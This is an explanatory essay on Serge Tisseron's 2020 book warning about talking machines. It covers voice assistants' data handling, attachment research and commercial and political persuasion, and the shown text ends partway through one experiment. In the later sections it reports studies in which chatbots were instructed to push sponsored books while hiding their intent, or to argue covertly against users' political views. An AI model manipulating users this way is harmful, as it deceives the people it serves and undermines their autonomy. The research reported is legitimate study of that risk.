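# Serge Tisseron's "L'Emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes" (2020) and its warning about voice assistants

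## What is the book, and how was it received?

*L'Emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* ("The insidious hold of talking machines") is a book by the French psychiatrist Serge Tisseron. Les Liens qui libèrent published it in 2020 with the subtitle *Plus jamais seul* ("Never alone again"). Tisseron uses "talking machine" to mean any device or program that converses in human language, including smart speakers, robots and chatbots. He argues that a voice leads people to treat such a machine as company, and that its maker can exploit this familiarity to collect personal data and influence what people do. The "hold" (*emprise*) in the title refers to this influence.

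Tisseron (born 1948) has written some forty books, many of them about family secrets, photographs and comics. French parents know him best for the 3-6-9-12 guidelines, his age-based advice on children's use of screens. He belongs to the Académie des technologies, a French learned academy, and in 2013 he founded an institute for the study of relations between humans and robots. His 2015 book *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* ("The day my robot will love me") dealt with artificial empathy, a machine's simulation of understanding or sharing a person's feelings. In an interview about that book, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le psychiatre Serge Tisseron lance l'alerte contre les robots*, he explained how he, a psychoanalyst, came to work on robots. He had studied people's relations with images, then with objects, then empathy between humans. People normally treat these differently. They use objects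 and throw them away, look at images as pictures of something else, and save tone of voice and facial expression for other humans. He thought humanoid robots would blur these distinctions.

Tisseron had already made much of the later argument in 2015. He wrote then that machines that adapt to our slightest wish would have unprecedented powers of seduction and therefore of manipulation, and that the trouble with AI might lie less in its power than in what its programmers chose to put into it. A few years later, in an opinion piece for the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* titled *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* ("The robot must remain a tool like any other"), he argued that the danger came from people misjudging what robots are. By 2020 his emphasis had shifted to the voice, and the machines he was writing about were on sale.

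Tisseron's book was out by the early summer of 2020, when he discussed it on a podcast just after its publication. The free-software association April posted a transcript, *Le robot, mon ami ?* ("The robot, my friend?"), under the date July 2018. That date must be a mistake, because the speakers refer to the Covid lockdown as recent and to the summer as about to start, and one of them mentions an international AI partnership that governments had launched in mid-June.

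On the podcast, Tisseron described the book's subject as the manipulative power of speech and said that he also extends the 3-6-9-12 guidelines to talking machines in it. He later added bracketed notes to the transcript, one of which is probably the most compact statement of his thesis. He writes there that the risk is that people will feel as familiar with these machines as with the people close to them, and so fail to look critically enough at the machines' manipulations. He does not see the risk as people confusing the machines with humans.

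### What a smart speaker does with a request

The book was topical because of the smart speaker. The year before, two French regulators, one for online copyright and one for broadcasting, published a joint study of these devices, Hadopi and CSA's *Assistants vocaux et enceintes connectées* (2019). They define a smart speaker as a loudspeaker with a wifi connection that people operate by voice, for example to play a song, order a taxi or keep a shopping list. Voice is the only way to operate one. The software that answers is a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri, which may also run on a phone, a television or a car.

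The clearest account of how a voice assistant handles a request is *On the Record*, a white paper that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, issued in November 2020. Before someone asks for tomorrow's weather, the device is on standby. Its microphones are on, and its software holds a few seconds of sound in a temporary buffer and checks them for the wake word, such as "Alexa", that starts a request. It does not store the audio at this stage.

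Once the user says the wake word, the device starts streaming sound, in many cases to the designer's servers. A program there often checks the wake word again, since the device may have reacted to something that sounded like it. If the user has supplied voice samples, the system can also identify who is speaking.

Software then transcribes the spoken request into text and extracts an intention (here, a weather forecast) and its variables, which engineers call slots (here, tomorrow). A dialogue manager selects the response scheme for that type of request. The system looks up what it needs, in a public database for the weather or in a customer account for a purchase, and fills in the slots. It composes a sentence, a speech synthesiser converts it to sound, the speaker plays it, and the device returns to standby. Some manufacturers run part of this process on the device instead of on remote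 servers.

In the CNIL's illustration, the voice assistant forecasts 3°C and rain, then reminds the user, Paul, to take his coat. The forecast alone, a database lookup, would have answered his question. Using his first name and mentioning the coat is what a family member would do, and the designer needs only one more line in a template to add both. Tisseron's argument is largely about small details like these.

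### How many people had one

Smart speakers were still new in France when the book appeared. Amazon launched its Echo in the United States in November 2014, but the first speaker to reach the French market was Google's, in August 2017. Amazon and Apple followed in June 2018. By the end of that year, according to Hadopi and CSA, French buyers could choose from about thirty models costing between about 50 and 649 euros. All except Apple's ran either Google's assistant or Amazon's. So when Tisseron writes about the makers of these machines, he is in practice writing mainly about two American companies, Google and Amazon, and to a lesser extent about Apple.

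In February 2019, one French internet user in ten owned a smart speaker, compared with about 25% of adults in the United States and 14% of the population in Britain. Of the French owners, 83% had had theirs for less than a year, and they mostly used them to check the weather, look things up and play music. About a quarter of users considered the device a gadget, and only 4% of internet users without one meant to buy one that year. A book on the hold of talking machines could have seemed premature in 2019.

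The market then grew faster than the buying intentions suggested. The *Baromètre du numérique* (2021), the official yearly survey of digital equipment by the research centre CRÉDOC, found that 20% of people aged twelve and over owned a smart speaker in 2020, up from 9% in 2019, and that 10% used one every day. Some of the rise in ownership may come from a change in method. Because of the pandemic, CRÉDOC replaced its usual face-to-face interviews with a survey of 4,029 people, most of them questioned online, between 4 December 2020 and 9 January 2021. People who answer online surveys are probably more likely than average to own connected devices, though the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. The lockdowns also contributed, since people stuck at home bought equipment of every kind (tablet ownership rose by fourteen points in the same year).

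When the book came out, somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of people in France had a smart speaker at home. Growth has since slowed but continued, and the share reached 33% in CRÉDOC's latest barometer, three points more than in 2024. Phone assistants were much more widely used from the start. In February 2019, 46% of French internet users had already tried a voice assistant on some device.

### Podcast, radio, lecture hall

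The book seems to have received few published reviews. It was discussed mainly in broadcasts and talks in which Tisseron took part, so most of what people heard about it came from him.

The exception was a podcast in summer 2020, where Tisseron faced an opponent. The think tank Institut Sapiens and the business newspaper *La Tribune* had invited him together with Laurence Devillers, a professor of computer science at Sorbonne University who works on detecting emotions in speech, and Ysens de France, a lawyer who specialises in military robots. Devillers, who had published her own book on emotional robots that March, objected that she had seen little confusion between machines and humans among the people she studied. But much of her irritation was about tone, and the word "insidious" in Tisseron's title gives that complaint some support. She said that anything that provokes anxiety fascinates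 everyone, and that people then forget to ask what the machines can actually do, which at the time was not much. Tisseron protested that he was trying to anticipate risks, which was not the same as fear. Devillers answered that the language frightened people, even if he was not afraid himself.

Tisseron and Devillers agreed more than their exchange suggests. When Tisseron said his book was about the manipulative power of speech, Devillers replied that hers was too. She also agreed with him immediately that smart speakers were not for small children. Tisseron does not seem hostile to the technology in the transcript. He said he hoped to live a very long time so that he could see very sophisticated robots.

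Tisseron and Devillers appeared together on 4 February 2021 on *Grand bien vous fasse*, a programme on the public radio station France Inter. Its presenter, Ali Rebeihi, asked whether listeners should be afraid of the coming decade. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, published an English translation of the introduction, which describes smartphones as digital cuddly toys whose loss distresses their owners, and machines as imitating people without feeling anything and speaking without understanding a word. According to the introduction, the two guests will help the audience to anticipate "the insidious hold of these talking machines and emotional robots". That phrase combines Tisseron's title with Devillers's, as if they had written a joint warning, and gives no sign of their disagreement the previous summer. On 9 February Serreau (2021) told teachers about the programme through a site of the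 French education ministry, in much the same words. Within a year of the book's publication, a warning about talking machines had become respectable material for schools, though this is better evidence of how well the theme spread than of how many people read the book.

On 27 January 2022 Tisseron spoke to nearly two hundred people at INSEAD, the business school in Fontainebleau, under a broader title than the book's, "The insidious hold of technologies, from screens to talking machines: how to react?" According to Pierre Saudubray's account, *Des écrans aux machines parlantes* (Lycée François Ier, 2022), most of the talk concerned screens, particularly the difference between people who grew up with the first home computers and those who grew up with a phone in their pocket. Tisseron discussed talking machines at the beginning and end. He described users who lose their temper with the machine,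 then apologise to it and ask whether it is all right. He said it becomes a companion they depend on, and that it can exploit their weaknesses to draw out personal information. Saudubray found the talk interesting and worrying.

Saudubray's write-up needs some care as evidence of what Tisseron thinks. Its summary ends by stating that the human now controls the machine, rather than the other way round, which is surely the reverse of what Tisseron meant. The write-up also says that smart speakers permanently listen to our conversations and that these conversations are stored on company servers. The CNIL distinguishes between listening and sending. It says the microphones are always on, but the device starts sending sound only after it detects the wake word or mistakes another sound for it. Such false triggers are one reason for the second check on the server, but they don't amount to continuous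 recording. Saudubray also cites a study by the company HomeServe that put French ownership at nearly 18% in 2020, but CRÉDOC's 20% is the safer figure.

### The author's view in 2026

By the time Tisseron next explained at length why he had written the book, chatbots had changed what readers understood by "talking machines". He gave this explanation to the journalist Laurent Ottavi in an interview of 13 September 2026, Élucid's *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026) ("AIs are more dangerous than screens and social networks"). Tisseron says that most of us discovered talking machines with ChatGPT, which he places in 2024 (OpenAI released it in November 2022), after smart speakers and Siri had prepared the way. Meanwhile, he says, laboratories were working on AI that could draw information from the web, condense it and, above all, set off emotional interactions.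 He likes to call the results machines with "artificial interactions", which keeps the French initials, IA.

According to this account, Tisseron wrote the book to warn that machines able to speak like humans would soon bring people into an entirely new world. The voice creates the illusion of a human presence, so people may become as attached to the machine as they would to a human, or more so, and come to depend on it. He adds that the makers' business model depends on users' attachment, whereas that of social networks depends on their attention.

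The 2020 transcript records what Tisseron predicted at the time, which is useful because authors tend to remember their old books as more prophetic than they were. In it, more than two years before ChatGPT, he observes that people still say little to their phones beyond simple commands. He predicts that in a few years they will probably talk a great deal with conversational robots, especially ones whose face they can see on the screen. His emphasis has since changed. In 2020 he stressed that familiarity lowers people's guard against manipulation, but in 2026 he puts attachment and dependence first and treats the smart speaker, previously the pressing case, as just a forerunner.

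Tisseron's language has not grown calmer. Ottavi writes in the introduction that Tisseron considers AI the most terrifying soft power ever invented, and thinks societies should treat it as a common good if they want to keep their autonomy and critical sense. PUF published his latest book, *Machines maternelles* ("Maternal machines"), subtitled "When AI takes care of us", in 2026.

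## Why would people become attached to a machine that talks?

Tisseron's psychological argument has four steps. A voice suggests that someone is there. People then credit the machine with more ability than it has shown. They begin to count it among their relationships, although they know it isn't alive. Once it has become familiar, they stop looking critically at what it tells them. This account comes from the 2020 podcast and his notes to April's transcript, not from the text of the book.

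### From a voice to a relationship

Someone who asks a stranger for directions, or for the price of bread, knows that the stranger can do far more than answer that one question. Tisseron thinks people assume the same of anything that talks to them or looks at them. That assumption was wrong for a smart speaker in 2020, which could forecast the weather only because engineers had built a weather function. Tisseron likes to say that the human is the weak link in the relation between people and AI. He had noticed that people try to trip up their speaker with awkward questions, discover that it isn't very clever, and then look forward to a cleverer model.

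A Université Paris Cité article about Tisseron's work adds a cultural explanation. The media, big technology companies and science fiction keep presenting robots as creatures with exceptional powers, and the West has given up thinking about how people relate to their objects.

Tisseron also thinks it matters who speaks first. Talking to a ticket machine in a railway station is convenient, especially when the keyboard doesn't work. People will credit much more to a hospital robot that greets patients by name and asks whether they slept well. By this reasoning, the smart speakers of 2020 were a mild case, since they mostly waited for their wake word.

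Research on computers supports the first step of the argument fairly well. In *Disclosure By Design*, a paper written mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) review several decades of studies. Even crude synthetic voices led people to attribute personalities to computers and be polite to them. People also assumed that a computer had stereotypically male or female expertise, depending on its voice. The researchers conclude that synthetic speech gives a stronger impression of personhood than text, even to listeners who know that a machine is speaking, because they automatically process intonation, accent and emotion as signs of who is talking and what that person wants. However, an impression of personhood is not the same as attachment, and the researchers acknowledge clear gaps in research on how people experience the newest voice systems.

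Tisseron argues that people can know a thing is a machine and still become attached to it because they use two separate judgments to tell the living from the non-living. The first is whether the thing has goals of its own. He says people get this right about talking machines because they know there is a programmer behind them. The second, which he describes as fast and intuitive, is whether the thing belongs to their circle of relations. This judgment goes wrong, and people will let these machines further and further into their social lives without ever believing them to be alive or autonomous. On this view, telling owners that Alexa is only a program doesn't correct the error, because they already know that.

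He offered no experiment to support this. He introduced the two judgments as an addition to Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow systems of thought, which Devillers had just mentioned, and they are probably best taken as a clinician's hypothesis. They do describe something recognisable. Julie Carpenter, an American researcher on human-robot interaction, told Holland Michel in *The Professor of Robot Love* about volunteering for an experiment at an academic conference in which a robot brought her a cup on a tray. She had to suppress an urge to thank it, felt silly, and then watched professional roboticists react in much the same way, although everyone there knew what the robot was.

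### A robot's eyes and a soldier's machine

Tisseron's own examples support his argument less well than Carpenter's cup would have. According to Tisseron, Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist known for lifelike androids, showed that people look a robot in the eye even when its eyes are obviously mechanical, as if they expected something from its gaze. Tisseron doesn't name the experiment, which makes the claim hard to check. It is plausible that people look at the eyes, but that they expect something is an interpretation. They may simply look at the part of a machine that resembles a face. The example also doesn't apply directly to smart speakers, which have no eyes.

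The other example is better documented. Some American soldiers, Tisseron said, became depressed when their bomb-disposal robots were damaged. Some asked for military honours for a destroyed machine, and some wanted a wreck repaired at any price so that they would get the same serial number back. He attributed these observations to the American military command. Carpenter's doctoral thesis, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), brought such stories to the public. Carpenter interviewed 23 people who disposed of explosives for the US military, 22 of them men according to the Christian Science Monitor.

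Many of them gave their robots names and genders. In PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013), she recalled that they would tell her they were angry at losing an important tool, then add "poor little guy" or mention a funeral. There is weaker support for the story of a robot that received a Purple Heart and a burial with a 21-gun salute, which Schroeder, a journalist at the Daily Dot, found in a Reddit thread.

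Some of the interviews describe something more ordinary than grief. A sergeant whom Carpenter calls Connor said his team named every robot, to be funny and keep morale up, when three men were sleeping in a truck with the robot in the aisle. They called one Danielle so that the most junior of them would have a woman to cuddle at night. (Carpenter changed the robots' names as well as the men's, because colleagues might have recognised them.) "Danielle got blown up so obviously she needed to be replaced", Connor told her, and he doesn't sound as if he wanted that particular robot back. But other operators did describe a sense of loss, or of personal failure when a robot failed through no fault of theirs. Carpenter thinks they experienced the robot partly as an extension of themselves, as players do with a character in a video game.

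The soldiers fit Tisseron's idea that people can know what a machine is and still treat it socially. In University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says*, Carpenter says that all of them clearly defined the robot as a tool, yet struggled with how to interact with it. But her thesis also found that they did not expect the same things of the robots as of human teammates, so if the robots had entered the soldiers' circle of relations, it was not as colleagues.

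The example fails as evidence about speech because the machines couldn't talk. Devillers interrupted to say that they weren't even robots, since people operated them remotely, and Tisseron conceded that they had neither voice nor eyes and looked like a box on tracks with an arm and a camera. When the host asked whether this differed from attachment to a car one has owned for years, Tisseron replied that the difference would come when the car started talking. But if soldiers can mourn a bomb-disposal machine that is as mute as the car, attachment doesn't need a voice. Carpenter points to other causes: the robot moves, does work that a human or an animal might do, keeps its operators safe, and depends on them to charge its batteries. Tisseron could argue that a voice would strengthen the attachment, and it might, but a smart speaker has few of these other qualities, so we can learn little about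 it from the soldiers.

The example also doesn't show that familiarity weakens judgment. According to ABC News' *Robot Empathy Could Affect Battlefield Mentality* (2013), the soldiers said their attachment never affected their performance. Carpenter still thought the army should look into it, since a soldier who has grown fond of a robot might hesitate to send it towards a bomb. People can't always tell when their judgment is impaired, so the soldiers' accounts are weak evidence either way.

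### Confusion or familiarity?

Devillers objected that users seldom confuse machines with humans. She based this on many interactions she had observed with elderly people in care homes, people with disabilities, and others both young and old. She saw deliberate projections, like those of a child who adores a teddy bear or a man who adores his car. She had found few people who fell for these systems, which she didn't think were intelligent enough, and she thought people could learn to expose them by steering the conversation until the machine said something absurd.

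The part about exposing machines is now out of date. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which language models passed for human in extended conversations, and they warn that people can no longer identify a machine by its robotic tone or unnatural phrasing. But Tisseron's reply never depended on people mistaking a machine for a human. If familiarity is the danger, Devillers's clear-headed users could be the people Tisseron worries about.

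He has not always kept to that position. *Le cri d'alarme d'un psychanalyste*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, summarises his fears about robots that give health advice. A male voice makes such a robot seem competent. The patient gradually forgets that it is a mass-produced machine still connected to its designer, and this forgetting is rather close to confusion.

Devillers also had a rival explanation for the loss of critical judgment, which was that people answer a machine at once, by intuition, without asking whether what it said was true. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) makes a similar argument about today's chatbots. It contrasts typing, where people can revise their words and read the answer at their own pace, with speech, which is more spontaneous and less self-monitored. If this is right, a talking machine could mislead someone on the first day, before they had become familiar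 with it.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for some months and measure what they believe the machine is, how close they feel to it, and how often they accept plainly bad advice from it. If Tisseron is right, people will accept more bad advice as they grow closer to the machine, even while their beliefs about it stay correct. If mainly people with mistaken beliefs accept more bad advice, Devillers's remedy of explaining the machines should work. If newcomers accept as much bad advice as long-time users, speed is the better explanation.

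There is good evidence that people can feel close to a machine while knowing that it is one. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which analyzed users' own accounts, found that they attached emotional significance to their exchanges with AI despite knowing it was artificial. Shi, Fang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). They had people discuss a recent emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or another participant, and told them beforehand which it would be. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. This looks very much like what Tisseron described, where relationships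 change even though people remain right about what they are talking to, but all of these conversations took place in writing, while his warning concerns voice assistants.

### Voice against text

The most direct test of the claim about voice is a four-week randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the others for the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned participants to typed text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also varied the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups. They defined emotional dependence as distress at separation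 from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day (minutes) | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness, relative to text (scale 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, relative to text (scale 1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Chatbot messages that expressed empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |

Tisseron's argument suggests that people would become more dependent with a voice, but the trial found less dependence. The loneliness and dependence figures are regression coefficients that adjust for each person's starting score and time spent. The differences are small, and dependence was low, averaging 1.45 after a week. Still, they run against his argument, and the more expressive voice did not have worse results than the neutral one.

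The result is less damaging to Tisseron than it looks, because it allows for time spent with the chatbot, and people talked for longer when the chatbot had a voice. It therefore leaves out one obvious way a voice could do harm, which is by keeping people talking. Across the trial, participants who spent more time each day ended up lonelier and more dependent. With heavy use, the advantages of voice faded, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing dependence may have caused the longer use instead of resulting from it.

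Fang and colleagues also gave the voice versions special instructions that changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, and the typed version was the most empathetic. People also revealed more about themselves in writing. The researchers suggest that typing is more private, and that readers can imagine whatever voice suits them. The trial therefore compared three somewhat different chatbots, and how warm their words were may have mattered more than how they sounded. Gausen and colleagues cite an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use that found more emotional cues in voice conversations, but those users had chosen to speak, whereas most participants in the trial had never used the voice mode before.

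Some exploratory results fit Tisseron's warning better. Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended up lonelier and more dependent. Those who saw the chatbot as a friend were more dependent and socialised less, and those who trusted it more were more dependent. The researchers asked about friendship and trust only at the end, so they can't tell whether these feelings came before or after the dependence and reduced socialising.

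The subject of conversation seems to matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues analysed the same 981 people and found that the share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose over the month from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Among those assigned to non-personal subjects, almost nothing changed. French owners of smart speakers in 2019 mostly made impersonal requests, and this evidence suggests that a month of such requests would hardly have changed whom they wanted to confide in.

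Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their trial couldn't test whether using one makes people lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial with such a group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Users who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. Attachment may depend at least as much on what a person is looking for as on how the machine sounds.

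Long-term users can become attached. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews studies of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose users described something like friendship and could form attachment bonds when they were distressed or isolated. It also cites a 2026 survey in which people who used AI companions more often were more attached to them. Those who were more attached tended to report greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. Participants answered only once, so the results can't show what caused what.

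Tisseron now emphasizes the voice less. Ludomag reports that he considers anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that are not human, the key mechanism and traces it back to ELIZA, a 1960s program that conversed entirely in typed text.

One recent experiment suggests that a more human voice may not lower people's guard. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to diagnose written cases and then played them an AI's recommendation, either in a human-like voice with breaths and hesitations or in a flat mechanical one. Participants could clearly tell the voices apart. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, with no significant difference between the voices. But the experiment had no text version for comparison, and eight short cases were too few for anyone to grow familiar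 with the machine.

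## What can a maker do with the user's trust and data?

The second half of Tisseron's argument is about the companies that make talking machines. He doesn't think the machines want anything, but Ottavi writes in his introduction to the Élucid interview that there is always a human behind them, with convictions, interests and intentions. People talk freely to a machine they have grown used to, and its maker can use what it learns from them, along with their trust, to steer what they buy or believe.

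Tisseron had described the commercial risk in an earlier interview with Paris Diderot, the university where he was an associate researcher. He imagined two ways to program a household robot. It could be its owner's favourite companion, playing, cooking and going for walks with them, or it could put them in touch with neighbours who shared their interests and remind them of friends' birthdays. He expected manufacturers to prefer the companion because it would be an excellent way to sell things. Its owner might well forget that it sent all their personal data to the manufacturer in real time, and that the manufacturer had designed it to carry targeted advertising.

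### Who chooses the pizza?

Devillers gave the simplest example of steering. In the April transcript, she imagines telling her Google Home that she would like a pizza. The device orders one from some merchant, which may have paid Google for the order. She says this is where the manipulation lies.

When a user asks Google's voice assistant for a pizza without naming a pizzeria, Google has to choose one. A search engine would show her a page of pizzerias, and she could scroll past the advertisements, but a speaker usually gives one answer. The CNIL raised this concern in its white paper, published in French in September 2020, because people can't easily judge a suggestion or find its source without a screen.

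It is less clear that any business was paying to receive such orders at the time. According to the CNIL, Google and Amazon passed shopping requests to their own online sales services first, and the assistant suggested items listed there. This already favours the maker, even if no pizzeria pays. But other companies could build applications for the assistants free of charge, and the CNIL only asked whether the makers might one day charge for a better ranking. Devillers also qualified her claim with "perhaps". Her example of a purchase was realistic, though. In the 2019 survey by Hadopi and CSA, 34% of 287 recent users had shopped online through their speaker, and people who bought by voice mostly bought small things such as meals and groceries.

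Oddly, the pizza example requires neither data nor attachment. Google would offer the same pizza to a first-time user it knew nothing about. With data, Google could go further, for example by suggesting a pizza at the hour when the customer usually decides not to cook. Familiarity with the assistant might keep the customer from asking about other options.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) describe an experiment similar to Devillers's example. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a Kindle book to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choices would be sponsored about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search engine. The others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading language models and showed its recommendations as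 a row of books to swipe through.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

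The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those that a participant thought the system had promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, but what the chatbot said about them had a very large effect, whichever model wrote it. The labels barely helped, as the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. When the chatbot hid its intent, its success fell by about a third, but it still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search engine.

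Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers told them which books had sponsors, the share who wanted to keep a sponsored book fell by about five percentage points, so most people stood by their choice. The harm looks modest here, but the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the rest. A real sponsor may be paying because its product would sell less well on its merits.

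The participants had only just started talking to the chatbot, which suggests that steering a purchase doesn't depend on a long relationship. They could also see other books on the screen. Someone who hears a smart speaker name a single pizzeria can't see the alternatives, so the order of the results may matter much more there than it did here, though Salvi and colleagues didn't test that.

### What the speaker hears and the company keeps

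In an account of the INSEAD talk for the Lycée François Ier, Saudubray reports that Tisseron also said the big technology companies use their servers to capture our personal data. Judging this claim requires distinguishing listening for the wake word from accidental recording, storage and human review.

The software inside the device scores each sound for how likely it is to be the wake word, and reacts if the score passes a threshold. Owners have to repeat themselves if the threshold is high, but the television can set the speaker off if it is low. According to the CNIL, engineers tend to set it fairly low on the device and run a stricter check on the server. This is convenient for the owner, but when the device mistakes another sound for the wake word, the recording has already left the house by the time the server rejects it.

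The CNIL's laboratory tested this with the two most common assistants in France, Amazon's and Google's. It put them in a room the size of a living room, where people talked and a television was sometimes on, and monitored their network traffic. Nobody gave the assistants an order, yet the usage history showed many activations. The CNIL doesn't say how many, but it notes that researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London got comparable results.

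Companies store users' requests, along with recordings made when the assistant activates by mistake. One German customer who asked Amazon for his own data received someone else's Alexa history, and journalists were able to identify that person from it. Google and Amazon can also add what they learn to an existing customer account. The CNIL says an assistant can add bedtimes, heating settings, cultural tastes and past purchases to a user's profile, and a Google account may already hold searches, YouTube videos and routes on Maps. In 2020 this profiling used only what people had ordered or asked for. But a voice can also reveal age, health and mood, and Amazon had applied in 2017 for a patent on classifying users' emotional states. When people share a speaker, the profile can also be inaccurate, since the maker may mistake a child's requests for a parent's.

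In the summer of 2019 it came out that employees or subcontractors of Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were listening to samples of the recordings to correct the software. The Hamburg data protection authority ordered Google to stop for three months, and the companies then either ended the practice or let users opt out.

In the best-documented case, the US government accused Amazon in 2023 of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. When parents asked Amazon to delete them, it deleted files in some databases but kept transcripts in others, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. For at least a year, 30,000 employees also had access to users' recordings, though many of them didn't need it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief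 and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the settlement required Amazon to pay the penalty, delete children's profiles after 18 months without use unless a parent objected, and honour deletion requests.

Tisseron said on the podcast that parents should know how a speaker can take their data without their noticing, and that children might tell it things their parents would rather keep private. The Alexa case supports both points. It gives less support to his further argument that the data can be used to manipulate people. The FTC explains that children's recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. On this account, Amazon used the data to improve its product, which may well be a misuse but is not an attempt to influence the child.

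Two other American lawsuits did allege that recordings led to advertising. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* traces the one against Apple to July 2019, when an anonymous subcontractor told the Guardian that accidental activations of Siri routinely captured sensitive conversations. The article mentions someone who talked to a doctor about a surgical procedure and then saw an advertisement for it. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). The order covers American owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained, or shared with others, through an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024.

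Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar complaints about Google Assistant but denied wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reports that a judge gave preliminary approval in March 2026 and set the final hearing for 1 October. Both companies settled, so neither case established whether an overheard conversation had led to an advertisement. A person who sees thousands of advertisements will sometimes, by chance, see one for something they have just discussed.

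The question is also open in France. The human rights league LDH complained about Siri to the Paris prosecutor in February 2025, after a warning from a former employee of an Apple subcontractor (LDH, *Violation massive de données personnelles sensibles par Siri, l’assistant vocal d’Apple*, 2025). Prosecutors announced an investigation that October, and Thomas Le Bonniec, a technology researcher, identified himself as the source (Storyboard18, *French Prosecutors probe Apple’s Siri over data privacy complaint*, 2025).

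Amazon has meanwhile come to rely more on its servers. Some Echo owners could once choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed their commands on the device. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reported that Amazon would withdraw it on 28 March 2025 to expand Alexa's generative AI. The change affected few people. According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, the setting existed on only three models, for users in the United States who spoke to them in English, so French owners never had it.

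Owners can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but they then lose the features that adapt Alexa to them, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025). The title is a little misleading, since the change concerns what the device records after it wakes. Still, sending these recordings to Amazon is the opposite of what the CNIL suggested in 2020, which was to process simple requests, such as setting a timer or turning on a light, on the device.

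### Can a machine change someone's mind unnoticed?

A maker that used a talking machine to influence people's opinions would have an effective tool. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with laypeople, elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, but AI still changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

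The researchers also asked for real donations to charity. The canvassers gained 6.6 points over a control group, while the AI gained between 16.6 and 26.0 points (95% confidence interval). The AI gave people concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, and they rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms measured, including emotional appeal. The AI's conversations were written, not spoken.

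Participants in such experiments have agreed to talk about the subject. Tisseron's word "insidious" suggests a slower process, in which a familiar machine influences people during ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested almost exactly this process in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks the participants just got used to it. Those who already used another AI could provide a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers had given their machine some of what Tisseron thinks a maker needs, namely familiarity and personal knowledge.

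They then divided the participants at random. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the chatbot without this instruction, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

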